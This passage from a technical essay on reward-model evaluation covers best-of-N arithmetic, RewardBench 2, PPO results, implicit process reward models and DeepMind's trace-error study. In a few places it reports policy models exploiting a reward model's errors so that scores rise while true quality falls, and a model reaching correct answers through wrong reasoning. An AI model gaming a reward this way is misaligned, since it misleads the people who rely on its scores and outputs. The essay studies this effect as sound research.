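With two candidates, the reward models are indistinguishable. With sixteen, the recognizer leads by 43 points when the policy model solves a tenth of its attempts but by only 4 points when it solves nine tenths, so results for weak and strong policy models are no longer symmetric. For N = 16, the gap between random and perfect choice (pass@16 minus pass@1) peaks at 78 points when the solve rate is about 17%, then falls to 50 points at a solve rate of 50% and 10 points at 90%. A large N therefore favors a weaker policy model than best-of-2 does, which supports Malik and colleagues' choice for their best-of-16 test.

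The ROC curve, a standard way to describe a classifier, captures the difference between the recognizer and the eliminator. Imagine accepting every candidate whose score exceeds some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of right answers that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that pass. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. If T(x) is the true positive rate at false positive rate x, the chance of a wrong pick becomes

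N(1 − p) ∫ [1 − pT(x) − (1 − p)x]^(N−1) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

Best-of-N accuracy on a single problem depends only on the solve rate, N and the reward model's ROC curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the geometry of the curve precisely characterizes this accuracy, and they confirm the main consequences of their theory with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500. One consequence is that results at small N generally can't predict results at large N, where only the start of the curve matters. The recognizer and the eliminator are an extreme case, since their curves enclose the same area but start differently. The recognizer's curve jumps to a true positive rate of 0.6 at a false positive rate of 0, while the eliminator's climbs gradually and reaches 1 at a false positive rate of 0.4.

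The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. On a single problem, this is the number a. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) lists AUROC among its measures but judges selection primarily by best-of-N accuracy, and the table above gives a reason for this. A tester who uses AUROC should compute it within each problem, because pooling the candidates from all problems would reward a model for giving higher scores to easy problems, which doesn't help it choose among solutions to the same problem.

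For verifiers that only accept or reject, the arithmetic is simpler. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that submits a random accepted candidate and counts as a failure if it accepts none. If the verifier accepts right answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, an accepted candidate is right with probability

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

Drawing more samples can't raise accuracy on the problem above this value. The eliminator behaves like a verifier with τ = 1 and f = 0.4, and its best-of-16 results in the table have reached this ceiling. The ceiling rises from 21.7% to 95.7% although the reward model stays the same, so a high best-of-N accuracy may be due almost entirely to a good policy model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also gives a bound for small N. The loss from wrongly accepted answers is at most N times the average false positive rate, so with N = 16 and an average rate of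 0.1%, it can't exceed 1.6 points.

### What a weak policy model costs

The derivation assumed that a stays the same when the policy model changes, which is doubtful. A weak model's wrong answers may contain arithmetic slips that are easy to spot, while a strong model's few wrong answers may rest on a subtle error in an otherwise careful solution. A reward model that is good at detecting such slips would do well with Tulu 3 8B SFT and might do much worse with a better policy model. Developers who want to select among a strong model's answers would then learn little from the test about the mistakes they need to catch.

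The opposite is also possible, since a reward model that learned mostly from fluent, well-organized solutions may judge clumsy ones badly. The experiments with PRM800K on other models' solutions suggest that such mismatches can be serious, although most of these experiments didn't separate the mismatch from other causes.

Malik and colleagues took the lack of correlation between test sets as a sign that strong policy models made the scores uninformative, and the arithmetic supports this. Another possible explanation is that reward models have more specialized strengths when the remaining errors are subtle, in which case results on different test sets would diverge even without noise. A larger set of harder problems would help separate the two explanations, because it would lower the strong models' solve rates without changing which models write the solutions.

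A weak policy model is less artificial when the reward model will be used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. That training usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning only, such as Tulu 3 8B SFT, so the reward model begins by judging answers from a model of this kind. Malik and colleagues also started their own training experiments from Tulu 3 8B SFT.

### RewardBench 2 scores, selection and training

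Across the 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result. Factuality scores tracked the overall results most closely, and mathematics scores predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. The correlation is high partly because the reward models differ widely in quality, which makes the good ones easy to tell from the bad. It also applies only to Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy model. By the arithmetic above, a stronger policy model would probably have given a lower correlation, even if the benchmark measured quality just as well.

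For the training experiments, Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. They varied each reward model's base model (the language model it started from) and the preference data it learned from. In the table, which groups their results, the best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

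| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu base, poor models trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

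The policy model scored 54.1 before PPO. Training with any of the nine matching reward models raised its score to about 60, even though the reward models' benchmark scores spanned almost 19 points. Benchmark scores were useful for identifying the deliberately spoiled reward models, but above a modest level, a higher benchmark score no longer meant a better policy model after training.

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and took the top three places in best-of-16. But they barely improved the policy model when used for training, and the one with the highest benchmark score raised its performance by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the gap remained. For the other 14 reward models, the published figures give a correlation with RewardBench 2 of about 0.7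 for best-of-16 and about −0.7 for PPO.

The mismatch was small, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model. They see no need to do this for best-of-N, and in their tests the mismatched Llama models were the best choice. Those models probably did well at selection because the underlying Llama model was more capable, which evidently outweighed any unfamiliarity with Tulu's answers.

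In a separate experiment on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked responses from eight language models. The reward models slightly favored responses from their own base model or closely related models. In its simplest form, this preference does not affect a best-of-N test with one policy model, because all the candidates come from the same model. It can affect the ranking when responses come from several models, which is one reason RewardBench 2 draws on a large pool of them.

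Other benchmarks were no better at predicting the training results. RM-Bench reuses prompts from the original RewardBench and varies the style and length of the responses. When Malik and colleagues ran it on the same 17 reward models, the three built on Llama got the highest scores, as they did on the original RewardBench and on the correctness part of PPE. All of these comparisons used only Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy model, so we don't know how far the pattern holds for other policy models.

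### Why a good ranking is not enough for training

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason why the best reward model for selection can differ from the best one for training. They prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N, because the candidate it scores highest is also the best of the N. When final answers are graded right or wrong, such a model reaches pass@N.

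The result covers only perfect rankings. An imperfect reward model can order more pairs correctly than another and still have lower best-of-N accuracy. A recognizer that singled out only half of the right answers would have a = 0.75, but at a solve rate of 0.5 its best-of-16 accuracy would be 99.3%, compared with 71.4% for the eliminator.

Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. PPO and similar methods raise an output's probability more the further its reward is above the average. If the reward model gives almost the same score to everything the policy model is likely to write, the policy model has almost nothing to learn from, even if the scores rank the outputs perfectly. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy model's outputs for a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a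 fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound on training time tenfold.

If a reward model gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, its reward variance on a problem is p(1 − p), where p is the policy model's solve rate on that problem. The same factor limits the gain in best-of-2. So when a policy model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, even a perfect reward model can do little to help, in training or in selection.

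A further theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy model arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets almost every comparison wrong. The inaccurate model can be faster because it scores one good output far above all the others. Another theorem constructs two reward models and two groups of policy models with equal starting quality, such that each reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. This is possible because a reward model may separate the outputs of one policy model well but give nearly equal scores to those of another. Low reward variance may therefore explain the poor PPO results with the Llama-based reward models, though a bias in their judgments could also explain them. Both theorems assume a simplified policy model in which every possible output has its own adjustable parameter, and training that follows the exact gradient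 instead of an estimate from samples.

Razin and colleagues therefore tested their conclusions on real language models. They used an existing reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several other reward models. One of these ranked outputs the same way as the stand-in but with smaller gaps between scores. Training with it improved true quality significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy model's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The exact values mean little because they come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect.

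Accuracy became more important as training continued. With the less accurate reward models, true quality leveled off sooner and could fall, because the policy model began to exploit their errors. Which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy model. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy model. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but true quality did not rise to match.

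### Accuracy and regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, asked how well accuracy on pairs predicts regret, their term for the loss from using an imperfect reward model. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the measure of true quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared the improvement from optimizing the substitute with the improvement from optimizing the "true" reward.

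The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. With both methods, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. Wen and colleagues expected the stronger link for best-of-N because it is a more localized and stable form of optimization. For best-of-N, accuracy was most informative when it measured whether a reward model could tell middling responses from poor ones. For PPO, the useful comparisons were between very good and middling responses, presumably because training pushes the policy model further toward responses with high rewards.

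Testing a reward model on the subject it would be used for also helped to predict its value for best-of-N selection, but not for PPO training. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N regret on mathematics, while accuracy in the other four categories had a correlation of at most 0.34. For PPO, the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15.

One result seems to conflict with the importance of the policy model. Wen and colleagues rebuilt the accuracy test with responses from the model they were optimizing, Llama-3-instruct-8B, and this didn't consistently improve the predictions. For best-of-N, the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original mixture of responses. The experiment's design may explain this. All ten reward models started from that same Llama model and differed in how many wrong labels they were trained on, which probably affects their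 accuracy on any model's responses. None of them judged one policy model's solutions well but not another's. The result is therefore better evidence about general quality than about the mismatches that affected PRM800K.

### Judges that evaluate well and train badly

The gap between evaluation and training persists in newer reward models that write out their judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, more often than judges that gave only a verdict.

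The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing models. At each step, the current writer produced two new stories and was trained toward the one the judge preferred. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. When judge and writer both had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 on an Elo scale, the system used to rate chess players. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. Partly trained reasoning judges sometimes gave better results than finished ones, even though the finished ones were more accurate.

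A best-of-N test with a fixed policy model can't detect this kind of decline, because the model that writes the candidates never adapts to the judge. It is less clear how far the finding extends, because the two kinds of judge differed in their training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The reference judge was also trained on Reddit votes, and it matched those votes on only 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. A smaller follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

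## Averaging over three policy models: the implicit process reward test of 2024

Malik and colleagues chose the one policy model that gave their test the clearest signal. In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) instead averaged best-of-N results over three policy models. They wanted to show that developers can get a PRM without collecting step labels. They also published the individual results behind each average, which show how often the ranking of reward models changes between policy models.

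### Step scores from whole-solution labels

An implicit PRM consists of two language models: a reference model and a copy of it that developers have trained further. Its score for a solution y is

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the whole text of y, and β is a constant. Training raises r for solutions with right final answers and lowers it for the others, so it needs only one label per solution. The step scores then cost nothing extra. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so r(y) is a sum with one term per token, and the terms that belong to a step add up to that step's score. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the trained model gives a step twice the probability that the reference model does, the step scores 0.05 × ln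 2, or about 0.035. If it gives the step half the probability, the score is −0.035.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that the step scores up to a given point in a solution add up to β log E[exp(r/β)], where E is the average over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from there. This exponential average lies between the plain average of r over those endings and the maximum, approaching the plain average when β is large and the maximum when β is near zero. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* uses the same kind of average to label steps, but estimates it by sampling 16 endings per step, which an implicit PRM doesn't need. By Yuan and colleagues' count, building a PRM with the Math-Shepherd method took about 39 times as much computation as building the cross-entropy version of their implicit PRM.

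The theorem holds even if r does not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the whole-solution score, but only a test can show whether either predicts correctness.

### Nine results and one average

Yuan and colleagues tested reward models on the 500 problems of MATH-500 with three policy models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A single sample from these models is correct 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2% of the time, respectively. Their description lists version 0.3 of the Mistral model, but their tables list version 0.2. They ran best-of-N with 4, 16 and 64 candidates for each policy model, then averaged the nine results for each reward model. Every PRM rated a solution by its lowest step score.

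The researchers compared 14 reward models. Six were public, and two were their own reimplementations of Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV, which trains a verifier on final answers and uses its predictions to label steps. The other six were implicit PRMs that differed in their training objective or in how the researchers balanced the data. DPO and NCA learn from pairs of right and wrong solutions, while KTO and cross-entropy (CE) learn from solutions labeled one at a time. The implicit PRMs and the two reimplementations all learned from the same data, which consisted of eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the three policy models in the test, generated these solutions.

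The table gives best-of-64 accuracy and the average over all nine results for eight of the reward models. RLHFlow, an open-source project, released two PRMs built on Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on data from Mistral and one on data from DeepSeek.

| Reward model | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single sample) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
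| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV, reimplemented | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit, CE | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |

The DPO version has the highest average of the 14 reward models, but it comes first in only two of the nine columns. Five different models come first in at least one column. If Yuan and colleagues had used only Mistral, the RLHFlow model trained on Mistral data would have won at every N. If they had used only the 70B model with four candidates, KTO would have won, even though its average is among the lowest.

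The gains also differ across the three policy models. With 64 candidates, DPO adds 19.2 points to Mistral's accuracy, 12.4 to the 8B model's and 9.0 to the 70B model's. Almost half of the total gain comes from Mistral, the weakest policy model, roughly as one would expect from the solve-rate arithmetic at large N.

### Two reward models with the same average

The two RLHFlow models both average 49.1, but the better choice for a developer depends on the policy model. With 64 candidates, the one trained on Mistral data is 5.0 points better when Mistral is the policy model, 5.2 points worse with the 8B Llama and 1.8 points worse with the 70B Llama. At N = 4 and N = 16, it is also better with Mistral and worse with the 8B Llama, by 2.2 to 2.6 points.

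The average of the three differences at N = 64 is −0.7. Their standard deviation is 5.2, so the standard error of the average is 5.2/√3, or about 3 points. The test therefore doesn't show which of the two is better in general, although the choice may make a difference of five points with a particular policy model.

Noise from the problem set could account for part of the reversal. If the results were independent, each difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, and neither 5-point gap would be convincing alone. The two gaps differ by 10.2 points, which would be about 2.4 standard errors from zero, and probably more if both reward models ranked the same candidates. But 14 reward models form 91 pairs, and this pair stands out because it has equal averages despite different individual results, so the calculation somewhat overstates the evidence.

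The DPO version's lead over the reimplemented Math-Shepherd is much more consistent across the three policy models, so the average fairly describes the result with each one. At N = 64, the lead is 2.0, 4.2 and 3.4 points, an average of 3.2 with a standard error of about 0.6. Both reward models learned from the same solutions, so the data can't explain the difference.

### What an average over policy models can settle

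It helps to split the difference between two reward models into parts. With policy model j, the difference is

d_j = δ + g_j + e_j,

where δ is the difference in general quality, g_j is how much better one of them happens to suit policy model j, and e_j is noise. Averaging keeps δ and shrinks the rest. If the g_j + e_j are independent with variance σ², the average over k policy models has a variance of σ²/k, so three policy models reduce the standard error by a factor of 1.7 compared with one.

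Three values also give a poor estimate of their own spread, so a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of the usual two. For DPO against Math-Shepherd, the interval is about 0.4 to 6.0 points, which just excludes zero. For the two RLHFlow models, it is about −14 to 12 points, which is too wide to show which model is better. These intervals also treat the three policy models as a random sample from a larger population, but the researchers picked them to cover different levels of ability.

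Another source of error, the choice of problems, may not show up in the spread. The three policy models worked on the same 500 problems, so if these happen to favor one reward model, they may favor it with all three policy models. The three differences would then agree closely but be off in the same direction. Suppose that each of DPO's leads has a standard error of 1.4 points from the choice of problems, as in the invented example of paired testing. The average then has a standard error of 0.8 points if these errors are unrelated and 1.4 points if they are identical. DPO's 3.2-point lead would be more than two standard errors above zero in both cases, but its standard error of 0.6 is too small.

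The average can also favor a reward model if one of the policy models generated its training data. DPO's nine-result average is 1.2 points higher than that of the RLHFlow model trained on Mistral data. Averaged over N, DPO trails by 1.0 point with Mistral, leads by 4.0 with the 8B Llama and leads by 0.7 with the 70B Llama. DPO was trained on the 8B Llama's solutions, and without that policy model the two reward models are roughly tied. DPO leads the RLHFlow model trained on DeepSeek data with all three policy models, so that result doesn't depend on including the 8B Llama. When the individual results are public, recomputing the average with each policy model left out in turn is a quick way to check for this effect.

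### Related policy models

The calculation above assumes that the g_j are independent. Two models from one family often share training data and habits of writing, so a reward model that suits one will tend to suit the other. If the deviations for any two policy models have a correlation of ρ, then k policy models are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three policy models are worth 1.5 and six are worth 1.7. No number of them is worth more than 2.

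An experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows how averaging can affect a conclusion. They removed the reference model from the DPO version in both training and scoring, so that scoring takes less compute. The average fell only from 50.4 to 50.3, and they report no loss of performance. With 64 candidates, however, accuracy fell by 3.2 points with Mistral and rose by 1.2 and 1.8 points with the two Llama models. These changes nearly cancel because two of the three policy models are Llamas. If each family counted equally, the average over all N would fall by 0.6 points instead of 0.1. That is still a small change, and a single run can't show that it is real, but a developer who works with Mistral models would want to know about it.

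Family isn't the only thing that matters, though. Across the 14 reward models, the best-of-64 results with the two Llama models correlate at only 0.17. Mistral's results correlate at 0.41 with those of the 8B Llama and 0.34 with those of the 70B. With so few reward models, these values are uncertain by almost 0.3, so their ranking is unreliable. But all three are low, and the gap in ability between the 8B and 70B models may matter as much as their common origin. Testers should therefore vary both family and ability.

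Yuan and colleagues also used the reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a reward model without training it on their data. They scored each step by the probability the model gave it. Under the minimum rule, each solution gets the score of its least probable step, and the solution with the highest score is chosen. With 64 candidates from the 70B Llama, this method reached 71.0%, compared with 68.8% for the reimplemented Math-Shepherd. With Mistral, it reached 18.4%, which was 8.4 points below Math-Shepherd. Choosing solutions that a Llama model rates as probable apparently works well when a strong Llama model wrote them, but much less well when Mistral did.

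### Why the individual results should be public

A developer who has already chosen a policy model cares about the result for that model, or for the most similar one in the test. An average measures how a reward model does over a range of policy models that the developer may never use. Only the individual results give readers both, because the average can be calculated from them.

They also let readers catch mistakes. Yuan and colleagues tried several changes to the DPO version's training data and reported the results in a separate table. That table gives an average of 49.3 for the unchanged DPO version, but the nine results beside it average 50.4, the same as in the main table. The other five printed averages are also too low, by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Their conclusion still holds with the corrected averages, because none of the changes to the training data raised the average.

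One of these changes was extra training on step labels from the Math-Shepherd method. The average after this training was 50.1. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless in general, because their labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best. The test also grades only final answers, which is another reason for caution.

### The number of candidates changes the ranking too

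With the 70B Llama and four candidates, KTO scores highest of the 14 reward models, at 72.6%. It scores only 67.0% with 16 candidates and 67.2% with 64, where it ties for tenth place. With 64 candidates it gets 27 fewer of the 500 problems right than with four. CE also falls between four and 64 candidates, from 70.6% to 67.2%. AutoPSV does even worse. With 64 candidates its choice is right 62.4% of the time, slightly less often than a single random sample.

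This is over-optimization again, and it depends on the policy model. The same KTO reward model improves from 15.6% to 18.6% with Mistral and from 49.6% to 50.8% with the 8B Llama as N goes from 4 to 64. AutoPSV stays at 52.2% with the 8B Llama. A test that used only the smaller policy models would not have shown the decline, and neither would a test that stopped at four candidates. An average over all nine results also hides it, since a reward model that starts well and declines can have the same average as one that is mediocre throughout.

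The overall ranking, which averages over three values of N, also mostly reflects the results at the larger values, because the reward models' scores differ more there. With Mistral, the scores of the 14 reward models span 3.8 points at N = 4 and 11.6 points at N = 64.

Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking of the four objectives also depends on how the scores are used to choose an answer. Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. On average, KTO and CE were less accurate than majority voting when they picked a single solution, but more accurate when their scores served as weights. CE then became the best of the four, ahead of DPO. This makes sense if a reward model sometimes gives one wrong solution a very high score, because that score does less harm when many candidates share the correct answer.

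### Why a reward model may suit one policy model and not another

The RLHFlow results suggest that a reward model does best on solutions like those it was trained on. That fits the Mistral column, where the reward model trained on Mistral data is ahead at every N. It doesn't explain why the one trained on DeepSeek data does better with the 8B Llama, since neither reward model was trained on solutions from that Llama model. The two training sets may also differ in size or quality, which Yuan and colleagues could not control.

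*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* gives a more specific reason why automatic step labels may transfer badly. A step's value depends on what the labeling model can do with it, so a sound step gets a low value if that model is too weak to build on it. The reward model then learns to give such steps low scores, even when they come from a stronger model that would have finished the solution correctly.

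The paper tests transfer with OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a policy model that solves 66.2% of MATH-500 in one attempt. The reward models were trained on solutions by a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, but they still helped. Raising the number of candidates from 4 to 64 improved accuracy only from 69.1% to 70.4% with the entropy-regularized reward model. With a second reward model, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.3%, and with a third it fell from 69.2% to 68.8%. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points, so an unlucky draw of candidates probably doesn't explain the plateau. When Mistral-MetaMath-7B generated both the training solutions and the candidates, a 3-billion-parameter reward model improved from 35.6% with 4 candidates to 41.9% with 64.

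Unfamiliar solutions may not fully explain the plateau. In the same paper, improvement on MATH-500 was weak from N = 4 to N = 64 even when DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct wrote both the training solutions and the candidates. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct is considerably stronger than Mistral-MetaMath-7B, so a strong policy model's subtler errors may be hard to catch even for a reward model trained on that model's solutions.

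The size of the reward model also matters. With Mistral-MetaMath-7B as the policy model, a 1-billion-parameter version of the entropy-regularized reward model stopped improving after 16 candidates, at about 37%, while the 3-billion-parameter version, trained on the same data, kept improving up to 64. KTO's decline with the 70B Llama could likewise occur because the reward model is too small to detect subtle errors. However, the DPO version has the same size and base model and shows no such decline, so the training objective must also play a part.

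Hou, Du and colleagues tested whether reward models transfer to a policy model from another family in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024). They trained ORMs and PRMs of different sizes on solutions by GLM models, then ran best-of-N with GLM4-9B-chat and with Llama3-8B-Instruct. During reinforcement learning, the policy model's solutions drift away from those that the reward model learned from, and they used the Llama model to imitate this shift. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the PRMs generally beat the ORMs with Llama as well as with GLM4, which Hou and colleagues take as a sign that PRMs generalize better.

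On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 9-billion-parameter PRM did badly with both policy models, while the 32-billion-parameter one did about as well as the ORMs. The PRMs had step labels only for mathematics. The smaller PRM was therefore more sensitive to an unfamiliar subject than to an unfamiliar policy model. Hou and colleagues plot these results as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

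Their reinforcement learning experiments also suggest that a fixed reward model helps a stronger policy model less. Training with a 32-billion-parameter reward model improved a 9-billion-parameter policy model by an average of 4.4 points over three reasoning benchmarks, and a 200-billion-parameter one by only 1.9 points. But the larger model started from a higher score, so it had less room to improve. This result is about training and does not directly apply to best-of-N.

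### Training a reward model for many policy models

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, trained a reward model to predict how much a partial solution helps the model that continues it. They gave partial solutions to six small language models and measured each model's gain, which is its solve rate with the partial solution minus its solve rate without it. They then put the gains on a common scale and averaged them over the six models. The partial solutions came from seven other models made by five organizations, so that the reward model would not learn one model's style.

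Average gain over the course of a solution followed a closely similar pattern for all six small models, but agreement on individual partial solutions was only moderate. Agreement was higher between models with similar solve rates, as would be expected if the value of a hint depends on what the solver can already do. A weak solver may need a hint that gives the right strategy, which a strong solver would find without help.

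Zhou, Cao and Ye then trained two more versions from the same measurements. One gave a weight of 0.6 to the weakest solvers and 0.1 to the strongest, and the other reversed these weights. In best-of-N selection, the version weighted toward weak solvers did better with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy model, and the version weighted toward strong solvers did better with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This is more direct evidence of a ranking change than the RLHFlow comparison, because the researchers changed only the weights. It doesn't isolate the effect of the policy model's ability, since the two policy models also come from different families.

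In the paper's beam search results, the effect of a larger search with the same reward model depended on the policy model. Beam search uses the reward model repeatedly to discard weak partial solutions while the policy model is still writing. With an ordinary PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels, increasing the search from 4 initial samples to 100 raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 69.2% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but lowered it from 43.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Repeated pruning relies more heavily on the reward model than a single best-of-N choice does, so declines of this size need not occur in best-of-N.

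### Tests with four and six policy models

Zhou, Cao and Ye used four policy models for their main best-of-N test, with up to 128 candidates and three sets of mathematics problems. Three of the four are Qwen models, and one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, is also the base of their reward model. They report that their reward model was best or nearly best across the policy models and problem sets. They show the best-of-N accuracies only as curves, so a reader can't easily repeat the calculations that are possible with Yuan and colleagues' table.

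*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a score for each of six policy models, averaged over five values of N from 8 to 128. Its new method, RSP, tracks the probability that a solution is still free of unresolved errors, and allows later steps to repair earlier ones. Across the six policy models, RSP averages 74.4%, compared with 74.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an existing PRM. RSP is ahead with four of the policy models and behind with two. The differences run from −1.6 to 2.3 points, and their average of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.6. Without the policy model that gives RSP its largest lead, RSP trails by an average of 0.1 points. Six policy models are thus enough to show that the two methods perform about equally well in this test, even though RSP needed far fewer step labels.

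The six are also less varied than the number suggests. Two are 70-billion-parameter Llama models, three are Qwen3 models, and the sixth is a Qwen3 model of 8 billion parameters that learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. That last one nevertheless produces the most unusual results in the table. The comparison with the older Llama model is instructive because a single sample from either is right about half the time:

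| Reward model | Training labels | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single sample) | | 43.6 | 51.6 |
| Supervised PRM | steps | 57.2 | 46.0 |
| OVM | final answers | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| Joint-Supervised PRM | steps and final answers | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | steps, much larger set | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| RSP | steps and final answers | 61.2 | 63.3 |

The supervised PRM, trained on human step labels, raises the Llama model's accuracy by 13.6 points but lowers the DeepSeek-trained model's by 5.6. The two models' solve rates are too similar to explain the difference. One likely cause is that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often make a mistake and then correct it, whereas the labelers of PRM800K usually stopped at the first error. Their labels therefore cover few corrected mistakes, and a PRM trained on them may reject a solution because of an error that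 the policy model later fixed.

RSP addresses this problem by representing repairs, but the table suggests that most of its performance comes from final-answer labels. OVM, which learned from final answers alone, scores within a point of RSP with the DeepSeek-trained model. Removing the repair mechanism lowered RSP's average over the six policy models by only 0.8 points.

Solution length may also play a part. The DeepSeek-trained model's single-sample accuracy is 51.6%, surprisingly low next to the 79.2% of Qwen3-8B, which is the same size and from the same family. If many of the DeepSeek-trained model's long solutions hit a length limit before reaching an answer, a reward model could raise accuracy a lot just by avoiding the unfinished ones. The results for a reward model trained on its own confident guesses about step labels fit this explanation, since it added 8.3 points with this policy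 model and at most one point with the other five.

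## Counting reasoning errors separately from answer errors: DeepMind's study of 2022

A best-of-N test counts a solution with a correct final answer as a success even if its reasoning is flawed, and adding policy models doesn't change this. Someone has to read the selected solutions to count the flawed ones. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) paid people to do this for ten systems that DeepMind had built to solve GSM8K problems.

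### Two error rates

Final-answer error is the share of problems that a system answers wrongly. Trace error is the share of its correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. In one of the study's examples, a model calculates that a man uses 6 face masks a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 by 2 to get the correct answer of 12 masks for two days.

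Uesato and colleagues excluded solutions with wrong final answers from trace error because they wanted to count the reasoning mistakes that checking the answer would miss. A tutoring program can discard any explanation that ends in a wrong answer, but a bad explanation that ends in the right one is much harder to filter out.

The annotators had to pass a test, and only 21 of 91 candidates did. They saw the problem, GSM8K's reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. For each of the ten systems, annotators judged 200 solutions with correct final answers. Two people judged each solution, for a total of about 4,000 judgments.

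### Equal answers, unequal reasoning

All ten systems used the same 70-billion-parameter base model. Some started from a version fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions (SFT), and the rest started from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt (few-shot). Some systems then went through final-answer RL, in which the model generates 96 solutions to each training problem and is trained on those with correct answers. In ORM-RL and PRM-RL, a reward model selects the samples used to train the policy model.

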